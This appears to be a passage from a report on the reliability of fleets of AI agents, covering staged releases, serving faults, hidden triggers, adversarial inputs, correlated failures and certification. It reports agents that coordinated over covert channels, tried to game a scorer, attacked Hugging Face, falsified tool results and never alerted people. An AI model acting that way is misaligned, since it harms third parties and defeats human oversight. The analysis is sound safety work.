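| 1 in 36.5 million | 1 | 0.003% | 300 years |

The operator also has to tell the new fault from the old ones. The old version already fails on 1 task in 10,000, so even a harmless update has a 10% chance of at least one failure in its first 1,000 tasks. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate, and the operator accepts a false alarm on one harmless update in 20. The operator then needs about 130,000 tasks to have a 90% chance of noticing the change, which would take ten instances more than four months.

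A fault takes as many tasks to appear in a canary release as in a full one, but fewer tasks fail in the canary while the operator reacts. If the operator needs two days to notice a failure and withdraw the update, a fault that strikes 1 task in 1,000 causes about 200 further failures in that time if the whole fleet has the update, but only two if ten instances have it.

A canary will usually miss rare, severe faults. If it does catch one, the harm has already been done, and even one instance can delete a database. For such faults it is better to replay recorded tasks on a copy of the operator's systems, where actions have no real effect. Suppose a fault strikes 10% of one kind of task, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the fleet's tasks. Ten instances would need 30 days of live work to have a 95% chance of encountering it. Replaying 30 recorded tasks of that kind gives the same chance in minutes,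 but only if the operator knows which kind to replay. An update can also make easy tasks hard, so the operator should replay a random sample as well. Replaying a full day's 100,000 tasks would probably expose any fault that strikes more than 1 task in 33,000.

Keeping some instances on the older version limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. If 200 instances stay behind and the update disables the other 800, the fleet can still do 20,000 tasks a day. The old version can also help detect faults in the new one. If each task goes to one old and one updated instance, a fault that the update introduced will usually make them disagree, and the task stops. The two instances still share any fault that the update didn't fix. The old version lacks the update's corrections, so the operator can't keep it forever.

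Rolling back a faulty version doesn't undo what it has already done, such as paying refunds or, at an AI company, helping to build the next model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to create later ones. Anthropic's stated aim is to slow self-improvement, but the delay also gives engineers some time to find faults in a model before it can influence its successors.

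### A GPT-4o update that its test users liked

A canary release can miss even a common fault if the operator measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

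Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably pushed the model towards flattery. With more users, OpenAI would have measured more precisely how much people enjoy flattery. The test and the training shared a weakness, much as a monitor can share one with the instance it watches.

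OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty update for roughly four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though some may not have used this model.

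### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic took much longer to repair a less visible problem later that year. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three faults in the systems that run the models, rather than to faults in the weights.

| Fault | Models affected | Start | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4–18 September |
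| Stray characters appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| The most probable text fragment sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25–26 August | From 4 September |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change at Anthropic on 29 August made it worse, and in the peak hour on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

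Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later requests tended to follow it. This clustering concentrates the errors in fewer tasks. Suppose each task takes 25 calls to the model and 0.8% of calls go to the wrong server. If each call is routed independently, 18% of tasks contain at least one misrouted call. If all of a task's calls go to the same server, only 0.8% of tasks are affected, but every call in them is misrouted. Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so clustered errors may do more harm.

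The missing fragments resulted from an earlier repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable fragment sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable fragments. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes.

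Anthropic releases changes to small canary groups first, but its tests missed these faults, partly because the results were noisy and partly because Claude recovered from many of the errors. Symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the rise with that day's routine change to its servers. An operator who uses canary releases only for new models would also be overlooking the risk from routine server changes.

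Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident record, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began. Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms had less trouble. Two of the three faults never affected them, and misrouting on Amazon's platform peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own platform. A fleet operator could therefore gain some protection by running the same model on two platforms. If the failure rate rises on only one, the fault is probably in the serving system, because a fault in the weights would affect both.

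### A similar case in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults, this time in the software around the model. They didn't affect customers who used the models through the API.

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Users found Claude Code less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
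- On 26 March, it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing continue on every later turn, until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. This harmed the quality of programming work, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The clearing bug had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that many of Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public one, so a canary group of employees can't replace a random sample of real work.

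Several weeks of testing found no problem with the word limit, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Such small drops take many trials to detect. If a model succeeds on 70% of tasks, an operator needs to run about 3,800 tasks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%.

Changes in behaviour can be much easier to detect than changes in the failure rate. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the method suits a canary release. Suppose the fleet's instances normally check a customer's order history on 95% of refunds. If an update lowers this to 90%, 1,000 refunds will include about 50 fewer checks, far more than the chance variation of about seven. The operator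 still has to find out whether the change does any harm.

### Restarts and the Boeing 787

Some faults depend on how long a system has been running, and restarting it in time prevents them. Each generator control unit on the Boeing 787 had a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which made the unit shut down into a failsafe mode. The counter probably stored hundredths of a second as a signed 32-bit number, which would overflow after 248.6 days.

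The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in a Federal Register order (2015) that if the four main units had started at the same time, they would all shut down together, even in flight. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, and the pilots could lose control. A laboratory test had revealed the fault.

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off each aircraft's power at least every 120 days, which it expected to take one hour and cost $85. At that interval, an airline could miss one restart and still have eight days to spare. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) took effect three and a half years after the first order. It gave airlines 12 months to have mechanics install new software on each aircraft, which ended the need for restarts.

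If an operator starts all 1,000 instances together after an update, a fault that depends on running time would strike them all at once. If the operator spreads the restarts evenly over a day instead, about 42 instances an hour reach the age at which the fault appears. The first few failures give some warning, and the operator can restart the rest before they fail. If each restart takes two minutes, only one or two instances are down at a time, which the fleet's spares can easily cover.

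### Clearing an instance's context and memory

An instance's weights don't change while it works, but its context and memory do. A misreading early in a long session stays in the context and can affect everything that follows. The operator can choose which parts of the context and memory to clear.

| What the operator clears | Faults this removes | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the running program, keeping the saved context | Overflowing counters, leaks of computer memory | Errors in the context, memory, shared documents and weights |
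| The context | Errors and clutter from earlier work | Errors in memory, shared documents and weights |
| The context and the instance's memory | False notes that the instance has saved | Errors in shared documents and weights |

Clearing too much context also causes failures. Anthropic's March 2026 bug kept deleting Claude's record of why it had made earlier choices. Claude carried on working, but it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. An operator can avoid most of these failures by clearing the context between tasks. If a task is too long for that, the instance should first save a summary of its goal, decisions and the reasons for them.

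Few studies measure how much performance degrades over long runs. Hägele and colleagues found long runs about as accurate as short ones. Overlong answers in the million-move puzzle were wrong far more often, but the model may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong. Neither study covers an instance that works for days, so operators can't use them to decide how often to clear the context.

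A fleet is large enough to test whether clearing context more often affects the failure rate. The operator could randomly assign 500 instances to start every task with an empty context and let the other 500 clear theirs once a day. In 30 days, each half would do 1.5 million tasks and have about 150 failures at the usual rate. If one half had 200 instead, the difference would be hard to explain by chance.

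### Servers that compute wrongly without an alarm

A damaged chip can produce wrong results without crashing or reporting an error, so the task finishes and looks normal. The 40 "lemon" servers in Meta's clusters had also passed automatic checks, but they made jobs fail visibly.

Suppose one of the fleet's 1,000 servers starts failing 1% of its tasks. The fleet's failures rise from ten a day to eleven, which is hard to notice because the daily count normally varies by about three. But the faulty server fails one task a day, while a healthy server fails one every 100 days. An operator who records which server handled each failed task can find the fault within days. The chance that any server in a healthy fleet would fail three tasks in three days is less than 1%.

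This works only for failures that somebody notices. To find the others, the operator can have every server regularly run a fixed calculation with a known result. If a fault affects 1% of calculations, running 300 gives a 95% chance of exposing it. A server that breaks between these inspections runs for an average of half the interval before the next one. In the example, it would spoil about 15 tasks with monthly inspections and three or four with weekly ones.

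The inspection has to run under the server's normal conditions. The missing-fragments bug at Anthropic came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on, so a special test mode might have hidden it. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

Redundancy is much more effective against hardware faults than against faults in the weights. Two servers are unlikely to make the same random error on the same task, so when one makes an error, their instances disagree and the task stops. This works only if the operator runs the two instances on different servers.

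### Withdrawing a whole fleet

Sometimes the operator has no safe version to go back to and has to stop every instance. OpenAI did this with some of its internal work twice in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the earlier stop, which came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI halted research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then built a more restricted way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

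In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* instead links the pause to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and says OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology develops.

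OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, ending its September pause, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement doesn't suggest that OpenAI had stopped its public services. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company was releasing new models again by 17 November.

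Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and wrong settings in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, which restoring an older model would not have done, and tightened its network restrictions.

The evidence that it was safe to resume comes mostly from OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

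A pause of 11 days would leave the 1,000-instance fleet with 1.1 million waiting tasks. The 21 spares that cover ordinary breakdowns would need about 17 months to clear them, even if no instance broke down. The operator would have to send most of the work elsewhere, perhaps to a backup model, or stop only part of what the instances do. If the danger is in payments, for example, the operator can block the payment tool and let the instances keep preparing refunds for people to approve.

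## Attacks, hidden triggers and instances acting together

The failures in the earlier sections are accidents. Some share a cause, but nobody chose it, and one instance's failure usually doesn't cause another. An operator also has to plan for attackers, for events that change every instance's behaviour at once, and for instances that influence one another. Each of these violates an assumption behind the redundancy calculations.

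| What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| An attacker sends the same harmful input to every instance | Tasks come from normal use, and nobody picks them for the model's weaknesses |
| An event sets off the same behaviour in every instance | The mix of tasks is stable, and tasks arrive independently |
| Instances influence or help one another | Two runs are independent once the task is fixed |

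### An input that works on every instance

The failure probability per task is an average over normal use, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose one refund request in a billion contains wording that makes an instance pay a false claim. The 1,000-instance fleet would receive such a request by accident about once in 27 years. An attacker who finds the wording can send it a thousand times in an afternoon, and it will probably work on most instances because they share their weights and prompt.

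If anyone can rent the fleet's model, an attacker can use a private account to try millions of wordings until one makes the model fail, and the fleet's operator will see nothing in its logs until the attack begins. Years without a failure are not evidence that the fleet can withstand an input it has never received.

A second model helps less against an attacker than against accidents. If one in ten of the inputs that fool the fleet's model also fools the second model, the second model stops 90% of those that arrive by accident. An attacker, however, can try about ten of them, find one that fools both models, and then send only that one, which the second model never stops. Against an attacker, the second model only makes the search ten times as long.

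A limit that doesn't depend on any model's judgement is harder to get around. If the payment system allows each account only one refund a month, an attacker needs another account for each additional false claim that month, however well the claim is worded.

Large fleets are also more attractive targets. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) consider an attacker whose gains grow with the size of the fleet but whose costs don't. If finding a working input costs $50,000 and each instance yields $100, an attack pays only against fleets of more than 500 instances. They also argue that better detection can shift an attacker's limited effort towards irreversible harm, because detection doesn't prevent that kind of harm.

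### Conditions that change every instance at once

A *hidden trigger* is a condition that changes a model's behaviour in a way its developers don't know about. Someone who tampers with the training data might plant one, so that the model behaves normally until it reads a certain phrase. A trigger can also arise by accident. For example, a model might handle an unfamiliar error message badly, and a failing supplier might then send that message to the whole fleet.

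Ordinary testing provides little evidence about a condition that hasn't occurred yet. If the trigger is a calendar date, the fleet can complete 109 million tasks without a failure, enough to appear to meet the yearly budget, and then every instance can fail the next morning. Staggered restarts don't help, because every instance reaches the date at the same time. A canary release doesn't help either if the old version has the same trigger.

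The operator can replay old tasks with future dates, failed tools or strange error messages, but this tests only the conditions that somebody has thought of. Random search is impractical for all but the simplest triggers. If the trigger is a particular pair of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 100 million possible pairs, and the whole fleet would need nearly three years to try them all at one pair per task. Trying every combination of three words would take about 27,000 years.

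### How about 700 agents joined an attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved both a shared trigger and influence between instances. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without open access to the internet.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software.

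In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research used about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to reconstruct what happened next. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

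The attack grew out of a mistake that the agents shared. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers that the test expected, but they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Hundreds of them then spent days looking for ways to deceive this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. A second instance asked to review the agents' reasoning would very likely have made the same mistake.

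The two reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. An AI classifier that picked one main motive for each agent chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but their account is the more detailed of the two.

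Agents joined quickly once the attack seemed to work. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent gained access to some of Hugging Face's files and another repeated the result, the share rose above 90%. Some agents also assigned work to others. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

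Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, then continued.

### What the other 500 agents show

About 500 agents, or four in ten of those that used the board, did not join the attack, but that share is not a refusal rate, and the investigators describe only one clear refusal. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, so at most 53 of them stayed out. Most of the other non-participants had probably stopped running before the attack or reached the board too late, though the investigators give no breakdown.

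Most agents behaved alike once they were on the board, but they varied much more in whether they found it. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands did, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to find it when the task was harder and when they were allowed more reasoning. An operator who sees isolated instances behave differently therefore can't assume that they will still do so when they can communicate.

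No agent alerted a person, although Wijk and colleagues found three to six that considered it. Some of those saw no way to do it or decided that it wasn't their task. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none did would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either the chance was far below 1% or the agents' silence had a shared cause, and in both cases the operator couldn't have relied on instances to report one another. An easy first step is to give every instance a simple way to contact a person, although this won't help if the instance sees no reason to use it.

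Shared weights may also have helped the agents coordinate. They often immediately understood very terse messages from unfamiliar agents. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, and an earlier message board had started without the main board's founder knowing. But agents running different models also worked together. About 95% of those in the attack ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

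Training explains part of this behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, but it found that some had occasionally improvised other channels during training. The training had reinforced this. Context also matters, since in preliminary experiments the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An operator gives the same prompt to the whole fleet, so an error in it could remove the protection from every instance.

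The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had falsified, though the cases found were small tests. A monitor that reads only an agent's transcript could miss more serious falsification.

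### Why a larger fleet doesn't dilute a common shock

Insurers can cover thousands of separate house fires because in any one year only a few houses burn. An earthquake damages many houses at once, and selling more policies in the same city doesn't help. Nagaraj and Lee apply this reasoning to fleets of AI agents. In their model, the harm that agent k causes in a given period is

L = aJ + ξ

where J is a common shock, a is the agent's exposure to it, and ξ is harm from causes that affect only that agent. The shock has size M with probability p and is otherwise zero.

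They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. As the fleet grows, the separate harms average out and ξ approaches its mean, μ. The common shock stays the same size for each agent. If the average exposure is 1 and the shock is rarer than the worst cases under consideration, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

where 1 − τ is the share of cases that count as the worst, here 1%.

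Suppose each instance fails 0.01 times a day from separate causes, and on one day in 500 a shared cause makes every instance fail three times. Each instance then averages 0.016 failures a day. The table compares this fleet with one that has the same average but no shared cause.

| Instances | Failures per instance on the worst 1% of days, separate causes only | With the common shock |
|---|---|---|
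| 100 | 0.058 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 0.016 | 0.61 |

On the worst 1% of days, a fleet of 1,000 instances would average about 28 failures in the first case and 618 in the second, although the yearly total is the same in both.

Dividing the fleet among several models makes the largest event smaller, but expected shortfall, the average over the worst 1% of days, may not reflect this. Suppose half the instances move to a second model, which has its own shock of the same kind on one day in 500. Each shock now affects half as many instances, but shocks come twice as often, so expected shortfall hardly changes. With ten models, it would fall by about half. The failure budget's limit on the size of a single event does reflect the improvement.

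Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce the risk of irreversible harm. That conclusion depends on their assumption that a review can't intercept an irreversible action, which operators can sometimes make false. If the fleet holds every large refund for an hour before paying it, a monitor has time to stop a bad one. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so its contribution is the structure of its argument rather than an estimate of the size of these shocks.

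### How separation limits spread

Separating instances can stop a problem from spreading between them, but it doesn't protect them from a common shock. Nagaraj and Lee describe spread between agents with a *branching ratio*, the average number of other agents that one affected agent passes the problem to. If each instance shares its output with 20 others, and each recipient has a 10% chance of being affected, the ratio is 2.

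When the ratio is below 1, an outbreak dies out after affecting an average of 1/(1 − ratio) instances, including the first. When the ratio is above 1, an outbreak can reach a large part of the fleet. In a randomly connected fleet of 1,000 with a ratio of 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 800 instances. The operator can limit an outbreak to 100 instances by dividing the fleet into ten groups of 100 that share nothing. Alternatively, reducing each instance's contacts from 20 to 5 lowers the ratio to 0.5 and the average outbreak to two instances.

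The operator has to count every route by which an outbreak can spread. An instance may pass on a corrupted file or persuade another instance to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee show that, under certain conditions, the ratios for the two routes can be added together. If each is 0.6, an operator who examines only files would expect small outbreaks, but the combined ratio is 1.2 and an outbreak could reach about 310 of the 1,000 instances. At OpenAI, the route was a software installation service that nobody had intended as a means of communication.

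Some routes are also outside the operator's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that failures can arise between the agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls are enough. The refund fleet's operator could separate all its instances from one another, and they could still all negotiate with the same supplier's agent.

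Instances that influence one another can share risk even if they run different models. Suppose each instance would take a forbidden shortcut on 1% of tasks if left alone, and adds a fraction λ of the fleet's average rate to its own. The average rate m then satisfies m = 1% + λm, so m = 1%/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.5 the rate is 2%, and at 0.9 it is 10%. If pressure makes instances imitate one another more, it could raise λ from 0.5 to 0.9 and multiply the whole fleet's failures by five. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this kind of risk remains however large the fleet is, even if every agent runs a different model, because the agents still share the pressure that makes them imitate one another.

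### Correlated automation failure

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano described a much larger version of this problem. He imagines a society that has handed much of its work to AI systems, some of which have learned during training to seek influence. These systems behave well as long as that is the best way to keep their influence. The danger comes when people depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if much of it failed at once.

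A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then start a cascade:

1. A few automated systems respond badly to the initial shock.
2. Their failures make the disturbance larger.
3. Other systems now face conditions further from those they were trained on, and more of them fail.
4. Human institutions also start to break down, which makes recovery harder.

Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. The systems don't have to communicate or agree on a plan, because the same crisis gives each of them a reason or an occasion to fail. The last three steps also don't require systems that seek influence, because ordinary models that work badly in unfamiliar conditions could produce a similar cascade.

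Such a crisis would make a backup fail just when people need it. Suppose that in normal times each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, so that 100 initial failures lead to 200 in total. If a crisis raises the average to 0.9, the total becomes 1,000, and above 1 the cascade may not stop by itself. People couldn't learn the higher figure from records of normal times. Christiano also worries that if people are good at correcting small failures, they may not see any medium-sized ones before a very large one, and so get no warning.

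His essay describes a possible future rather than measuring a risk. The Hugging Face incident supports one part of it, since hundreds of agents changed their behaviour together when their circumstances changed. The incident is much weaker evidence for AI systems that seek lasting influence, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people.

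### Whether reliability engineering still applies

Some AI safety researchers reject plans that depend on one powerful AI system to restrain another, comparing them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from a bigger Godzilla. One of their objections is that reliability engineering relies on failures being random and mostly independent. When failures are deliberate, combinations that would almost never occur by chance can happen every time.

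Reliability measures depend on what is unlikely to happen by accident, but security measures such as digital signatures depend on what an attacker is unable to do. A checksum, for example, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file to detect damage. A good 32-bit checksum misses random damage about once in four billion cases. But someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, and the check then misses the change every time. A digital signature protects the file because making a valid one requires a secret key that the attacker doesn't have.

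One reply is that engineers have never been able to assume independence. Storage engineers know that disks from the same batch tend to fail together and that replacing one disk puts extra strain on the rest, so they allow a larger margin. The beta-factor model and the separate protection systems at Sizewell B exist for the same reason. These examples show that reliability engineering does account for shared faults, but they don't address deliberate ones. Operators estimate the shared fraction β from past failures, and an opponent can change its behaviour afterwards.

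Others reply that adding safeguards still makes it less likely that all of them fail, unless their failures coincide perfectly. That holds only if a new safeguard causes no failures of its own. On Flight 903, for example, a monitor intended as a safeguard blanked the pilots' displays.

A further reply is that separately built systems may have less reason or less ability to cooperate with each other than two copies of one system. Using two developers' models doesn't require more AI in total, since the operator would have run two instances anyway. The operator can also give each model a reason to expose the other, for example by giving more work to a model that reports a real problem. The critics answer that people may have little to offer systems much more capable than themselves, and may not be able to tell which of two reports is true. (Whether it is easier to align one system or many is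 a separate argument.)

Operators of today's fleets control which instances run and what they can reach, so incentives of this kind are at least possible. But the July incident shows that different models don't automatically keep each other in check. GPT-5.6 Sol joined an effort another model had started, without an agreed reward. OpenAI trained both models, so the incident provides no evidence about models from different developers.

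An operator can test each model it plans to combine by sending 300 instances a message that appears to come from another agent and asks for help with something the rules forbid, then counting how many help, refuse or report it. If none helps, the true rate of helping with messages of that kind is probably below 1%. The test should also include messages claiming that many other agents have already joined, because the agents at OpenAI behaved most alike in that situation.

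## Whether to certify the model, the system or each instance

A regulator, insurer or customer who has to approve the 1,000-instance fleet could examine the model, the whole system built around it, or every instance. All the instances have the same weights, so testing those weights a thousand times would be wasteful. But instances can differ in memory, tools and permissions, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. Testing each instance separately would be too slow, because at 100 tasks a day it would take about 3,000 years to show from one instance's record that the instance fails on fewer than 1 task in 36.5 million, the limit in the example's budget.

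### Aviation's three approvals

Under Part 21 of the US aviation regulations, a *type certificate* approves a design, a *production certificate* approves a manufacturer's system for building copies of it, and an *airworthiness certificate* approves one aircraft. If a manufacturer with a production certificate built the aircraft, its owner gets the airworthiness certificate without further proof, though the FAA may inspect the aircraft first. The certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

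| Approval in aviation | Counterpart in a fleet | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Weights, prompt, tools and serving software, for a stated range of tasks | Tests and records from many instances together |
| Production | The process that puts this design on every server | Comparison of files, and calculations with known results |
| Individual aircraft | One instance's memory, permissions and any changes to its weights | An automatic check at the start and at intervals |

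A fleet operator can check copies far more easily than an aircraft maker can, because a program can confirm within minutes that every server holds exactly the approved weights and prompt, while no two wings are exactly alike. But the process that runs the model needs its own approval, because three faults at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse without any change to the weights.

Memory is harder to check because there is no approved copy to compare it with. The operator can instead approve limits on it, such as what an instance may save, how long it may keep a note and who else may write to its memory.

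Instances can also differ in their permissions. Suppose ten of the 1,000 instances may pay refunds of any size, while the rest have a low limit. If those ten do about 1.1 million tasks in three years without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that they fail on fewer than 1 task in 365,000. If the operator then gives all 1,000 instances the same permission, that evidence is compatible with 100 failures a year across the fleet, even though no instance had failed before the change.

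Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, changes the model's weights. In aviation, a supplemental type certificate covers a modification and its effects on the rest of the aircraft. This works because engineers can usually trace those effects. Nobody can yet reliably trace the effects of changing a model's weights, so a fine-tuned model should count as a new design unless the operator has strong evidence that the original model's test results still apply.

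### What reopens an approval

The European Union's AI Act applies its high-risk rules to systems and treats a model as a component of a system. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess it before selling it or putting it into use, though these duties don't apply yet. One assessment covers every copy of the system. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including documentation, but don't need advance approval for each model. A refund fleet is probably not high-risk under the Act, but its operator faces the same choice between certifying the model, the system or each instance.

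A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Under the US aviation rules, the decision depends on how much of the evidence a change affects. A change needs a new type certificate if it is so extensive that it requires a nearly complete new investigation.

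Replacing the fleet's model would almost certainly need a new approval under the aviation test. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose equally strict reliability certificates, which apply only to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that produced the data.

A strict rule that restarts the failure-free count after every model update severely limits the reliability an operator can demonstrate. After t years without a failure, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the whole fleet, whatever its size, has at most about 3/t failures a year. An operator that updates the model every month can therefore never show that the fleet has fewer than about 36 failures a year.

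The operator could avoid some restarts by deciding in advance which changes require one. A lower payment limit can't cause larger wrong payments, so it needn't restart the count for that kind of failure. A repair to the model's behaviour is different because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

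### Why two approved instances may not make a reliable pair

Testing two instances separately can't establish how often they will fail together. If each fails on 1 task in 10,000, their failures might coincide never, always or anywhere in between, so the fleet could have anywhere from 0 to 3,650 joint failures a year.

Testing two instances together shows how often both fail at once, but not how often three would. If every pair among three instances fails together 365 times a year, all three could fail together anywhere from 0 to 365 times a year.

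A short joint test can also mislead. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. The same could happen in the fleet. If 1% of failures have a shared cause, a pair fails together 37 times a year, but a week of joint testing on all the fleet's tasks has an even chance of showing no joint failure.

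Assuming that instances fail independently is dangerous when the instances are redundant, but Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it is cautious for a chain, where every instance has to succeed. If four instances each succeed on 90% of tasks, the chain succeeds on 66% if their failures are independent and on 90% if they all fail on the same tasks.

Without an assumption about how the instances' failures depend on each other, their individual success rates may not guarantee that a chain of them ever succeeds. If four instances in a chain each succeed on 75% of tasks, each might fail on a different quarter of the tasks, and then the chain completes none of them.

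### A bound from measured joint successes

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a certificate that needs no assumption about how failures depend on one another. It gives a lower limit on the chance that several instances all succeed, and it works as follows for four of them:

1. Count how often each instance succeeds, how often each pair does and how often each group of three does.
2. Put a range around each of these 14 counts, wide enough that all the ranges are correct together with 95% confidence.
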